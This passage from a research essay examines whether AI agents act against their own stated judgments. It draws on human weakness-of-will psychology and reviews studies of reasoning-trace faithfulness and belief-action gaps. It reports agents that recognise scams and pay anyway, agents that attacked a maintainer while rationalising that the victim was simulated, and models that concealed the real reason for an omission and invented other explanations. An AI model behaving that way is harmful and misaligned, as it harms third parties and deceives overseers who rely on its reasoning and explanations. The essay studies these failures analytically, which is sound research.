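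Yang counts an "akratic slip" when a model answers the baseline question correctly and then gets another version wrong. He tests three models, each with four methods of choosing words from the model's probabilities. The table shows how often the models that answered the baseline correctly also got the other versions right, with a range where the four methods gave different results.

| Model | Reworded | After filler text | Under temptation |
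|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |

Rewording and distraction rarely changed the answers (first two columns), so random variation doesn't explain the larger drop for Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of pressure. The model kept 99% to 100% of its correct answers when told that many people disagreed, 80% to 83% when offered a decoy, and 70% to 80% when asked a leading question. Across models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to do better under social pressure but slightly worse on leading questions.

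These results are better described as ordinary inconsistency. The form of pressure most like a human temptation had almost no effect on the three models in the table. The leading questions had the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, and they are confusing in themselves. A bare "no" to "It's not Paris, is it?" can mean either that it isn't Paris or that the questioner is wrong.

The test also doesn't show that a model still held its first answer when it gave the second. It may have been persuaded, or the new wording may have produced a different answer. Yang doesn't say whether the first answer was still in the model's context. If it wasn't, the model couldn't have seen its earlier commitment. The model also doesn't choose an action, so at most the benchmark could detect epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while judging the belief unjustified. But the benchmark doesn't test whether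 the model considers its new answer justified.

Yang also asked 11 leading models whether scheming is the best course of action, all things considered. All 11 rejected it, yet according to Yang many of them had behaved like schemers in tests that OpenAI described. He calls this a strong indication of akrasia. It is weak evidence, because the question described no situation with anything to weigh up, despite the words "all things considered", so the models were judging scheming in general. Several also allowed exceptions. OpenAI's o3 said that scheming was "rarely" the best course, and ChatGPT-5-Thinking said that it might be defensible to protect witnesses. A model can hold such a general view and still judge a particular act to be justified.

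Yang calls his method preliminary and "way too simplistic". A better test would give an agent a real choice of actions and let it write down which one it judges best overall. Researchers would then check that the agent had not withdrawn that judgment before acting, and repeat the run to see how often it acted against the judgment.

### When the action is better than the judgment

Even a clear case of akrasia need not be a mistake. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. When the time comes, he can't bring himself to do it. His action is better than his reasoning, which leaves out his affection for Jim and much else that matters.

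According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argued in 2000 that acting against one's best judgment can be rational, because that judgment is just another belief and can be wrong. Her example is Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and the work doesn't suit her talents, but she dismisses these feelings whenever she reconsiders. If she impulsively quits because of them, she acts against one belief but in line with many of her other beliefs and desires. Arpaly concludes that Emily acts rationally, even if she can't explain why.

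Defenders of the traditional view reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion has still reasoned badly, even if things turn out well. Tenenbaum suggests instead that, because Huck did the right thing for the right reasons, he may never have really judged that he should hand Jim over, even if he told himself so.

Some agents' actions are also better than their judgments. In *ScamWorld*, Qwen3.8 Flash wrongly called some legitimate sites scams when asked, but it completed every task on legitimate sites, as it should have. It hadn't written those verdicts during the tasks, though, so it wasn't acting against a conclusion it had stated.

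More importantly, the comparison with Huck fails because his affection for Jim is a good reason to protect him and doesn't make him protect everyone he meets, whereas Qwen3.8 Flash also fell for some of the real scams. A general tendency to finish the user's task would explain both results, and an agent acting on that tendency is right only when the site happens to be honest.

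## Fast and slow thinking as an explanation

Davidson left the causes of weakness of will to psychology, where the best-known candidate explanation is dual-process theory. It holds that human thought combines fast, automatic responses with slow, deliberate reasoning, and that the two can disagree. Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, gives the example of people afraid of flying who drive long distances because the car feels safer, even though they know that driving is more dangerous.

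Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the theory, define slow thinking by its use of working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Fast thinking doesn't need working memory. If language models work in a similar way, an agent might reason to the right conclusion while a faster process picks the action. More reasoning should then make its actions match its conclusions, which happens in some tests but not in others.

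### Choosing the bowl with worse odds

In a 1992 experiment by Epstein and a colleague, people could win money by drawing a red jelly bean without looking. A small bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and a large bowl held 100 beans, 10 of them red. The chance of winning was the same with either bowl, but most people preferred the large one, and many paid ten cents to make sure they could draw from it. Several said they felt foolish because they knew the odds were equal, but that more red beans still felt like a better chance.

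When the researchers only described the choice to people, with no money to win, the vast majority said they had no preference and wouldn't pay a cent. Epstein attributes this to people wanting to appear rational. Similarly, the *ScamWorld* agents recognised a scam in an interview but paid it during a task.

In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (Denes-Raj and Epstein, 1994), the large bowl was the worse choice. The small bowl always offered a 1 in 10 chance, and each red bean drawn won $1. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) reports that 61% of people chose the large bowl when it held 9 red beans in 100, and 40% when it held 7. According to Epstein, 20% to 30% chose it even with 5, which halved their chance of winning. Many of these people told interviewers that they knew the odds but had felt torn between them and the bowl with more winning beans.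 Some of those who chose the small bowl said they'd had to resist the large one.

The mistakes cost players little money. On average, a player lost one cent per draw by choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10, and five cents by choosing 5 in 100. The interviews also came after the choice, so they are weaker evidence of what people thought as they chose than a statement made beforehand would be.

Some of the errors may not have been caused by the number of red beans. Dale and colleagues had students choose between two virtual urns 300 times. The students chose wrongly in 41% of the rounds where the small urn had better odds and in 24.5% of the rounds where the large urn did. The attraction of more red marbles can't explain the second figure, because in those rounds it favoured the right answer. The gap between the two figures shows that the bias is real, but the 1994 percentages probably overstate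 it.

Others may not have understood the odds, in which case choosing the lower chance didn't go against their own judgment. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, offered 170 students a real draw for a candy bar, and 63 of them chose a 9% chance over a 10% chance. The error rate was 48% among students who scored low on a numeracy test and 27% among those who scored high.

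### Holding two answers at once

The psychologist Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that people can hold two contradictory answers at the same time, and that this shows they have two reasoning systems. He compared this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

His best-known example is Linda, a character the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman invented. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The scientist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer but wrote that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", insisting on the wrong one.

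*Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis* (Mugg, 2013) reconstructs Sloman's argument. In Sloman's argument, a single reasoning system could give only one answer to a question at a time, but people sometimes have two contradictory answers at once, so they must have more than one system. Sloman uses "belief" broadly, to include an inclination towards an answer that is too weak to act on.

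Mugg objects that Sloman never shows that people hold both answers at once. They may instead switch between the two, as people do when a drawing of a cube seems to flip. Sloman asked five colleagues, who said the Linda problem felt more like the illusion with the lines than the cube. Mugg gives their reports little weight because the colleagues were not naive subjects.

He also thinks that some apparent contradictions come from an unstated premise. In one study, Sloman told people that all electronic equipment had a made-up property and asked how likely it was that all kitchen appliances had it. People who had agreed that kitchen appliances are electronic gave an average answer of 0.76, although logic seems to require 1. But a hand-operated egg beater is arguably a kitchen appliance, so people may have doubted that all kitchen appliances are electronic. Someone reading an agent's log can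 likewise think an action contradicts the agent's conclusion when the action is consistent with an assumption the agent never wrote down.

Sloman's argument doesn't carry over to language models, even if it holds for people. A single network can assign probability 0.8 to "Remove" and 0.2 to "Pay now" for the same prompt. By Sloman's broad definition, it has two contradictory beliefs, but it is still one system. Signs that an agent leans toward two conflicting actions are therefore not evidence that separate fast and slow systems are competing inside it.

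### Noticing an error and leaving it uncorrected

Many dual-process theories assume that people who notice a mistake in a fast response will correct it. On this view, errors persist because people put too little effort into slow thinking, are overloaded or lack the relevant knowledge. Risen (2016), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, argues that noticing and correcting are separate, so people can recognise that an intuition is irrational and follow it anyway, which she calls acquiescence. Risen and Nussbaum (2015), in *Believing What You Don't Believe*, apply this to superstitions, which people often keep acting on after admitting to themselves that the beliefs make no sense.

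Daniel Walco and Jane Risen tested the idea in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (2017). They required evidence that a person had a faulty intuition, acknowledged it was irrational, and followed it anyway. They looked for this combination in a version of the bean task, a lottery exchange, blackjack and a football coaching decision, and found it even when following the intuition had a downside. According to MindBlog's *When intuition overrides reason* (2017), between a third and a half of people followed a gut feeling despite knowing better.

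Walco and Risen's 2016 poster describes a control for ordinary errors in the marble task. People chose between a tray with 10 red marbles out of 100, a 10% chance, and a tray with 1 out of 9, an 11% chance. In the control condition, the 10% tray held 1 red marble out of 10, so the odds were the same but the worse tray no longer had more red marbles. Carelessness would affect both conditions, so if people choose the worse tray more often when it has more red marbles, the number of red marbles is the likely reason.

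Walco suggested in APS's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* that people are more likely to give in to an intuition when they can find a reason to treat their case as special. A blackjack player might accept that the odds favour taking another card but feel that this hand is different. People may also give in when ignoring the intuition seems to have worse consequences than ignoring the odds.

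### What the theory predicts for agents

Machine learning researchers often describe models in terms of fast and slow thinking. Choosing an action without writing anything first resembles fast thinking, and writing a reasoning trace resembles slow thinking. If the comparison is right, agents should act against their stated conclusions more often when they act immediately than when they reason first.

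Some results fit this explanation. In Sobotka and colleagues' strategy games, newer models that could reason before choosing mostly lost the preference for a particular letter. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the gap between belief and action also narrowed after reasoning.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 18 models on 1,076 tasks, each with a list of tools such as a weather service or a database. Some tasks required tools for every part, some required none, and some were mixed. Asking for the capital of France and today's weather there is a mixed task, because a model knows the capital but has to look up the weather.

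The researchers first asked each model which tools were essential, without letting it do the task. In a separate run, they gave it the task and recorded the tools it used. They then subtracted one kind of mismatch from the other:

gap = share of tasks with a right answer and a wrong action − share of tasks with a wrong answer and a right action

On tasks that required tools, the standard version of Qwen3-235B answered correctly but acted wrongly in 43.87% of cases, and answered wrongly but acted correctly in 1.29%, a gap of 42.58 points. In the version trained to reason first, these figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a gap of 1.96 points. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning turns correct judgments about tools into correct actions.

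The other settings don't support such a simple conclusion. In the table, a positive number means the model's answers were right more often than its actions.

| Model | Gap when tools were needed | Gap on mixed tasks | Gap when no tool was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 42.58 | −4.35 | −37.18 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 1.96 | −9.16 | 6.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 10.00 | −5.97 | 8.55 |
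| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 3.87 | −13.92 | 33.67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, standard | 6.78 | 8.97 | 17.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 4.51 | 9.78 | 17.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 44.51 | 25.27 | 10.30 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 15.81 | 72.55 | 35.67 |

On tasks that needed no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap rose from 8.55 to 33.67 points with reasoning, while Qwen3.5-397B's stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the largest gap of any model on tasks that required tools. GPT-5 named the right tools for mixed tasks 82% of the time but used exactly the right ones only 9% of the time.

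A model with a small gap can still perform badly, because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out. GPT-4o's gap on mixed tasks was exactly zero. Each kind of mismatch occurred in 4.89% of cases, but in 89.40% both the answer and the action were wrong. Likewise, a large gap can mean that a model's answers have improved while its actions haven't.

Qwen3-235B's improvement may come from a greater readiness to call tools rather than from following its own judgment better. On tasks that required tools, the share of correct actions rose from 55% in the standard version to 95% in the reasoning version. On tasks that required none, it fell from 45% to 18%, because the reasoning version called unnecessary tools more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same way, though by less. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 used tools less in both settings than DeepSeek-V3.2, a non-reasoning model from the same company,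 so it did worse when tools were needed and better when they weren't.

The benchmark also relies on judgments that models give when asked, so none of its mismatches is strictly a case of acting against a stated conclusion. Some may not be mistakes, since a model can say that a tool isn't essential and then use it to check its work without contradicting itself. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks that required no tools, despite calling tools in most of them.

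### When agents reason and still go ahead

Other experiments are harder to reconcile with the prediction, because the agents did reason, sometimes at length. In *DECEPTICON*, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for more tricks when it was allowed to reason more, though perhaps partly because it had become more competent. Some *SEAM* agents worked out in writing that an action was unsafe and then confirmed the action. In AISI's recreation of its July incident, some agents weighed the harm to the maintainer and attacked anyway.

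The theory could still be right if slow thinking took place but failed to override a strong fast response, as seems to have happened in the bean experiment. But the prediction would no longer follow, because the simple comparison with fast and slow thinking doesn't explain when reasoning overrides a fast response.

Slow thinking can also justify the fast response. In 1975 the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans suggested that people solving a logic puzzle were inventing reasons for choices they had made on other grounds. Epstein found a related effect when he asked people how they would react to stories of various misfortunes and how a rational person would. After reacting intuitively, people tended to think their reaction was the rational one. Mythos 5's increasingly poor arguments that its victim was simulated fit this pattern, and so does the *DECEPTICON* agent that talked itself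 into the "HOT DEAL". If an agent uses its reasoning to justify what it was already inclined to do, more reasoning may improve the justification without improving what the agent does.

The comparison has a deeper problem. One network produces both the reasoning and the action, so there is no second system that could check the first, and the "slow" part consists of many fast steps whose results stay in the context.

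This doesn't rule out every version of the theory. Evans and Stanovich distinguish two types of processing, which don't have to belong to separate parts of the mind. Like working memory, a trace lets the model store an intermediate result and use it in a later step. That helps with tasks that need several steps, such as estimating an opponent's habits and then calculating the best reply. But an agent that has already written "this is a scam" has finished the calculation. It now has to act on the result, and more reasoning gives it another chance to find a reason not to.

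### The dispute among psychologists

Psychologists disagree about whether human thinking divides into two distinct types. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories are too vague to test properly, and that the evidence doesn't show two separate systems. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that the theories group together features that often don't occur together. Fast thinking is supposed to be effortless, unintentional, unconscious and hard to control, but a practised typist finds each key quickly and without effort while typing on purpose. Evans and Stanovich answer this kind of criticism by saying that only the role of working memory defines the two types, and that the other features merely tend to accompany one type or the other.

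De Neys argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023) that the main mistake is to assume that some answers can come only from deliberation. Many theories attribute the wrong answer in a reasoning problem to intuition and the right one to slow thinking that corrects it. But when researchers asked people for an immediate answer and then let them reconsider, most of those who reached the right answer had given it at the start, as Corser and colleagues note in their review of this work.

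Corser and colleagues' results also show that slower isn't always better. Students who took longer over the marble trays did better across all the trials, but not on the first difficult trial alone. In another task, students predicted six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones. The best strategy is to say "red" every time, and the students who did so tended to be quicker.

An agent's quick response can also be the correct one. In *DECEPTICON*, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the air fryer pop-up only when its reasoning was short.

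### Whether acquiescence fits better

Acquiescence describes these agents better than the simple fast-slow picture, in which noticing an error leads to correcting it. An agent that acquiesces can reason well, identify the problem and still go ahead.

This explanation also fits AISI's finding that an instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5, while facts about the harm did not. If the model had attacked only because it failed to notice the harm, the facts should have been enough to stop it. However, Anthropic found that a thought about harm prevented most attacks when it came early, so noticing a problem does sometimes change what the model does.

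The agents' excuses closely match Walco's suggestion about special cases. Agents wrote that this particular victim was simulated, or that this particular user had asked for the purchase, and rarely that attacking strangers or paying scammers was acceptable. But such excuses also make it harder to call the behavior acquiescence, because someone who acquiesces still admits that the intuition is wrong. An agent that has persuaded itself that its victim is simulated has changed its mind, so it meets neither the definition of acquiescence nor that of acting against a stated conclusion. The closest match is the run in which Mythos 5 wrote "proceeding regardless", although even there it left open that the site might be simulated.

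The intuition is the weakest part of the comparison. Walco and Risen tested a specific one, that more red marbles mean a better chance, and they could remove its influence by changing the trays. Nobody has identified an equivalent in agents that object to an action and then take it.

Their control condition suggests a way to look for one. Researchers could have an agent write down which of two actions is better and then choose between them. They would keep the facts the same but vary one feature that might attract the agent, such as whether the worse action completes the user's task. If the agent chooses the action it judged worse mainly when that action completes the task, a pull towards finishing is a likely cause. If it chooses that action equally often in both versions, something else must be the cause.

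## Whether the reasoning controls the action

Explanations based on weakness of will and dual-process theory both depend on an agent's written conclusion having some influence on what it does next. If the text has no influence, an agent that writes "this is a scam" and then pays has produced two inconsistent outputs rather than overridden a judgment. Researchers test for this influence by changing a model's reasoning trace and checking whether its answer or action also changes. The effect ranges from almost none to near-complete control.

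### What makes a trace faithful

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition taken from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. A faithful reasoning trace can still be wrong, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes. If a shopping agent misreads a kettle's price as $25 instead of $35, writes "$25 is within the budget" and buys the kettle for that reason, its trace is faithful despite the error.

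Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate two links that the word "faithfulness" often covers. The link from computation to trace, the model's written reasoning, is strong when the trace accurately describes what the model was computing. The link from trace to answer is strong when the trace constrains what comes next, which they call being "load-bearing". A trace can have one property without the other. For example, an agent might write a warning only because careful assistants usually write one, and then hold back because the warning is now in its context. When an agent acts against its stated conclusion, the link from trace to action matters most.

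### Unmentioned hints and altered steps

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could give an answer because of a bias planted in the prompt and explain the answer without mentioning the bias. According to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers running such tests add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. If the model's stated reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count that reasoning as unfaithful. In 2025 Anthropic ran tests of this kind on reasoning models, which, according to Jia and Mu, mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time.

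Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can leave something out without being false, because a short text can't report everything in a large computation. When models wrote 16 traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra traces hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting. One mention in 16 traces is a lenient standard, since a supervisor normally has only one trace to read.

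Hint tests check for influences on the answer that the trace omits. An agent that writes a warning and then pays anyway shows the opposite problem, because its stated reason seems to have no influence. Lanham and colleagues tested whether stated reasoning affects the answer by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The trace therefore controlled the answer, even though the correct figure was still in the question.

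How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the task. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, compared with more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning. Larger models' answers tended to depend less on their written reasoning, probably because those models could answer more of the questions without it.

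Jia and Mu found a similar pattern when they took reasoning traces that had led Gemma 2 9B to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. The alterations differed between these tasks, but harder tasks still led to more wrong answers when the alteration was the same. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task.

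A correct answer after an altered step doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace, because it may have read the step and noticed the mistake. The researchers had a language model sort these correct answers into silent recoveries and deliberate corrections. The silent share ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded the instructions, so only the share of wrong answers is reliable.

These results suggest that a trace controls the answer mainly when the model needs the trace to work out the answer. A model can click "Pay now" on a checkout page without working anything out, so a warning it writes in its trace might have little effect. But a trace can also control a choice that the model could easily make without it.

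### Thoughts that change the answer and go unmentioned

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the private reasoning of three models. They used 50 requests with a predictable item in the answer, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without the inserted sentences, that item appeared more than 99% of the time. The inserted thought was to leave that item out, for either a hostile reason (the model hates humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). After the model answered, the researchers asked it why it hadn't mentioned the item.

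| Model | Kept the item, hostile thought | Kept the item, plausible thought | Admitted the hostile reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

These models didn't need a reasoning trace to think of Einstein, yet an explicit instruction in the trace, "I must avoid Einstein", was usually enough to keep him out of the answer. A trace's influence therefore depends on what it says as well as on how difficult the task is.

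When asked about the omission, the models mostly invented other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues call this concealment and report that activity patterns associated with deception and flattery were strong during these replies. The figures also fit a more innocent explanation, that training discourages hateful statements and so could make the models less likely to repeat the hostile reason. Qwen3-235B admitted the plausible reason four times as often as the hostile one. The models may also answer a "why" question with whatever explanation usually fits such an omission.

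Asking an agent afterwards why it paid a scammer is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning trace, because an agent can act on a sentence in the trace and then give an unrelated explanation.

### When the statement never governed the act

If a football commentator says "he has to pass here" and the player shoots, the player hasn't shown weakness of will, because the commentator's words don't control what he does. If an agent's trace were this kind of commentary, the contradiction between writing "this is a scam" and paying anyway would need no special explanation. The model would have learned to write sensible remarks and to complete checkouts, and on this occasion the two would not match. The agent would still be unsafe, but we would only need to explain why it paid, without assuming that its stated conclusion should have stopped it.

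This explanation can't cover every case. The thoughts that Hao and colleagues inserted changed most of the answers, and a thought about harm that Anthropic inserted early prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks. The explanation fits better once an attack is under way, when similar edits had almost no effect. How much a sentence influences the agent's actions seems to depend on when the agent writes it.

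Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) studied this timing in three models. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. They kept only traces that had clearly helped, which excluded questions the model could answer without reasoning. Depending on the task, the decisive sentence came after 13% to 23% of the trace for gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models then kept writing, often in language that suggested doubt or rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that such continuations were the most common mismatch between trace and answer in nine open models.

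The later text in a reasoning trace usually has no effect because it agrees with the answer the model has settled on, but text that contradicts that answer can still change the outcome. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers in the later part of gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems, the answer changed in 28% of cases. Their description of the later text as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the decision without affecting it, is therefore too strong.

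An agent that first raises an objection after it has settled on paying may therefore raise it too late to make much difference. To test this, researchers would have to cut the trace just before the objection and force a choice, then do the same just after it. If the probability of paying barely changes, the objection had little effect on the choice. If the probability falls sharply and the agent still pays, the objection influenced the choice but not enough to prevent the payment.

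### Where agents depart from their reasoning

A trace can also control the action completely even when its conclusion contradicts its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated the reasoning from the conclusion in simulated poker games. The agents wrote their reasoning, stated a decision on a labelled line such as "DECISION: call", and then submitted a move.

The move contradicted the labelled decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a simple program to find the decision in the free text, the apparent rate was 26% for the Claude model and 22% for the Gemini model. The program often picked the wrong option from sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A language model that judges whole traces should make fewer such mistakes, but the result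 is a good reason to distrust high contradiction rates drawn from free text.

Most of the real inconsistency came earlier, between the rule an agent stated and the conclusion it reached. Wang had the agents write down their equity (roughly, the share of the pot they expected to win), the pot odds (the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot) and the rule they were using. In one hand, the Claude model estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly stated its rule, which was to raise if its equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. The difference was about 0.25, so the rule required a raise, but the model decided to call.

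The Claude model made 218 errors of this kind, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. If it had been unable to compare two numbers, it should have erred in both directions. Wang suggests that phrases such as "marginal strength" overrode the rule, but in the example that phrase comes after the decision, so it may be a justification rather than a cause. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. That instruction also explicitly required the model to raise, so the improvement doesn't show that the hedging caused the errors.

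Mouseli and Moayedi found similar results with their file system. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. A row of dots of the same length didn't have this effect, so the content of the reasoning was responsible. They then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, and the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

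In the remaining mistakes, the action also matched the reasoning. In the test where an event locked a file after the agent had noted that it was unlocked, Qwen3-8B reasoned again and still moved the file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, its new reasoning had concluded that the file was unlocked. Each of these files had also changed state earlier in the history, and the agent seems to have confused the latest event with an earlier one. Numbering the events halved the errors in a repeat of the test. Anyone who compared only the history with the action would think the agent had ignored the latest event.

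In both experiments, the conclusion is easy to act on. An agent that has written "DECISION: call" only has to copy a word, and "the file is unlocked" leads directly to a command. "This looks like a scam" names no action, so the agent still has to work out that it should stop, close the page and tell the user, and it may never do so. This could explain why AISI's instruction not to attack worked when statements about harm did not, though no one has compared the two kinds of conclusion in otherwise identical tasks.

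### The belief-action gap in a maze

The studies above compare an agent's actions with its words, but Okcu and colleagues compare them with beliefs decoded from the model's internal activity and measure how much a mismatch harms performance. In their experiment, gpt-oss-20b moves through a maze on a nine-by-nine grid with 39 open squares. At each step it sees the whole grid and is told whether it holds the key, but it receives no record of earlier moves. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

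They first trained probes to estimate where the agent "thinks" it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together these give a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s*. They then estimated what the agent wants by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that assigns values to states so that the agent's observed choices look sensible. Writing *V*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that move *a* leads to from *s*, the belief-action gap for a chosen move *a* is

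R = max over *a*′ of Σ *q*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*′) − Σ *q*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*)

The first part is the expected value of the best move under the agent's belief, and the second is the expected value of the move it made. R is zero if the agent chose the best move according to its belief.

Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that it is in state A and with probability 0.2 that it is in state B. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while going right is worth 0.2 in A and 1 in B. The expected values are

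- left: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- right: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

If the agent goes right, R = 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44. Going left also carries some risk, because the agent might be in B. If it could learn the true state before moving, it would always get 1, which is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 more than it can expect from going left. The total expected loss from going right is therefore 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.64. Okcu and colleagues separate these two parts because an agent that lacks information needs different help from one that doesn't use the information it has.

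They compared moves the model made at once with moves it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its decoded belief more closely, even though that belief had become vaguer. The researchers conclude that reasoning doesn't work simply by giving the agent a clearer picture of the maze.

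A vaguer belief can lower R without improving the agent's choices. In the example above, if the belief weakens from 0.8/0.2 to 0.6/0.4, going left is worth 0.60 and going right is worth 0.52. An agent that goes right would then have an R of only 0.08, although its move is the same. Vaguer beliefs probably do not fully explain the fall in R, because on maze states not used to train the probes, uncertainty rose much less, from 2.788 to 3.020, and R still fell by more than a third, from 0.316 to 0.199.

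The estimated values are a more serious weakness. The researchers inferred them from the agent's own moves, separately for the conditions with and without reasoning. On new states, these values predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning but only 29.2% of those made without it, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large gap may mean that the agent acted against its values or that the method estimated them wrongly. The figures support the idea that reasoning brings actions closer to beliefs, but they don't reliably show how large the gap is.

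### When the preferred move settles

The same study also tracked the agent's preferred move through 1,276 traces by stopping each one at many points and forcing a move. The move the agent would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of a trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through. In 753 cases the agent also explicitly wrote down its decision, and the preference had almost always settled by then, typically 523 tokens earlier.

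The model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a belief. The researchers asked it six questions about its surroundings at many points along 46 of the traces. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the preference moved from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of those 161 the model answered all six questions correctly both before and after.

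A settled preference can still be changed. The settling point is defined in hindsight, as the last change in the trace, and a single inserted sentence could often still redirect a strong preference.

Longer transplants also had a large effect. The researchers paired the description of one maze position with the beginning of a trace written for another position, where the agent had chosen a different move. On average, the model gave the move chosen in the other position a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. This held whether they transplanted the first 10% of the trace or the first 90%.

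Most of what this model writes before choosing a move describes the grid, so a short transplant mainly supplies a false account of where the walls are. The model may have relied on that account over the real grid and chosen a move that made sense for it, rather than following a decision in the transplanted text. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

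The direct edits to internal activity that the researchers tried were much less effective at changing this model's action than rewriting the text. Pushing the activity towards a particular move worked no better than a random push. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another trace produced that trace's move in 20.8% of cases.

### Needing a tool and calling one

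In the maze, reasoning narrowed the gap between belief and action. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied decisions where the relevant knowledge might never affect the action. They gave four small Qwen and Llama models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

Whether a model needs a calculator depends on the model, so the researchers first had each one answer every question ten times without tools. They counted the tool as unnecessary for a question if the model got all ten answers right, and as necessary otherwise. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. Models either called the tool unnecessarily or failed to call it when they needed it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

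These mismatches include very different mistakes. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly made unnecessary calculator calls, which waste a little time, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call the calculator when it needed it. The definition of need is also strict. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten without the tool still counts as needing it, though it may be reasonable for the model to skip the call.

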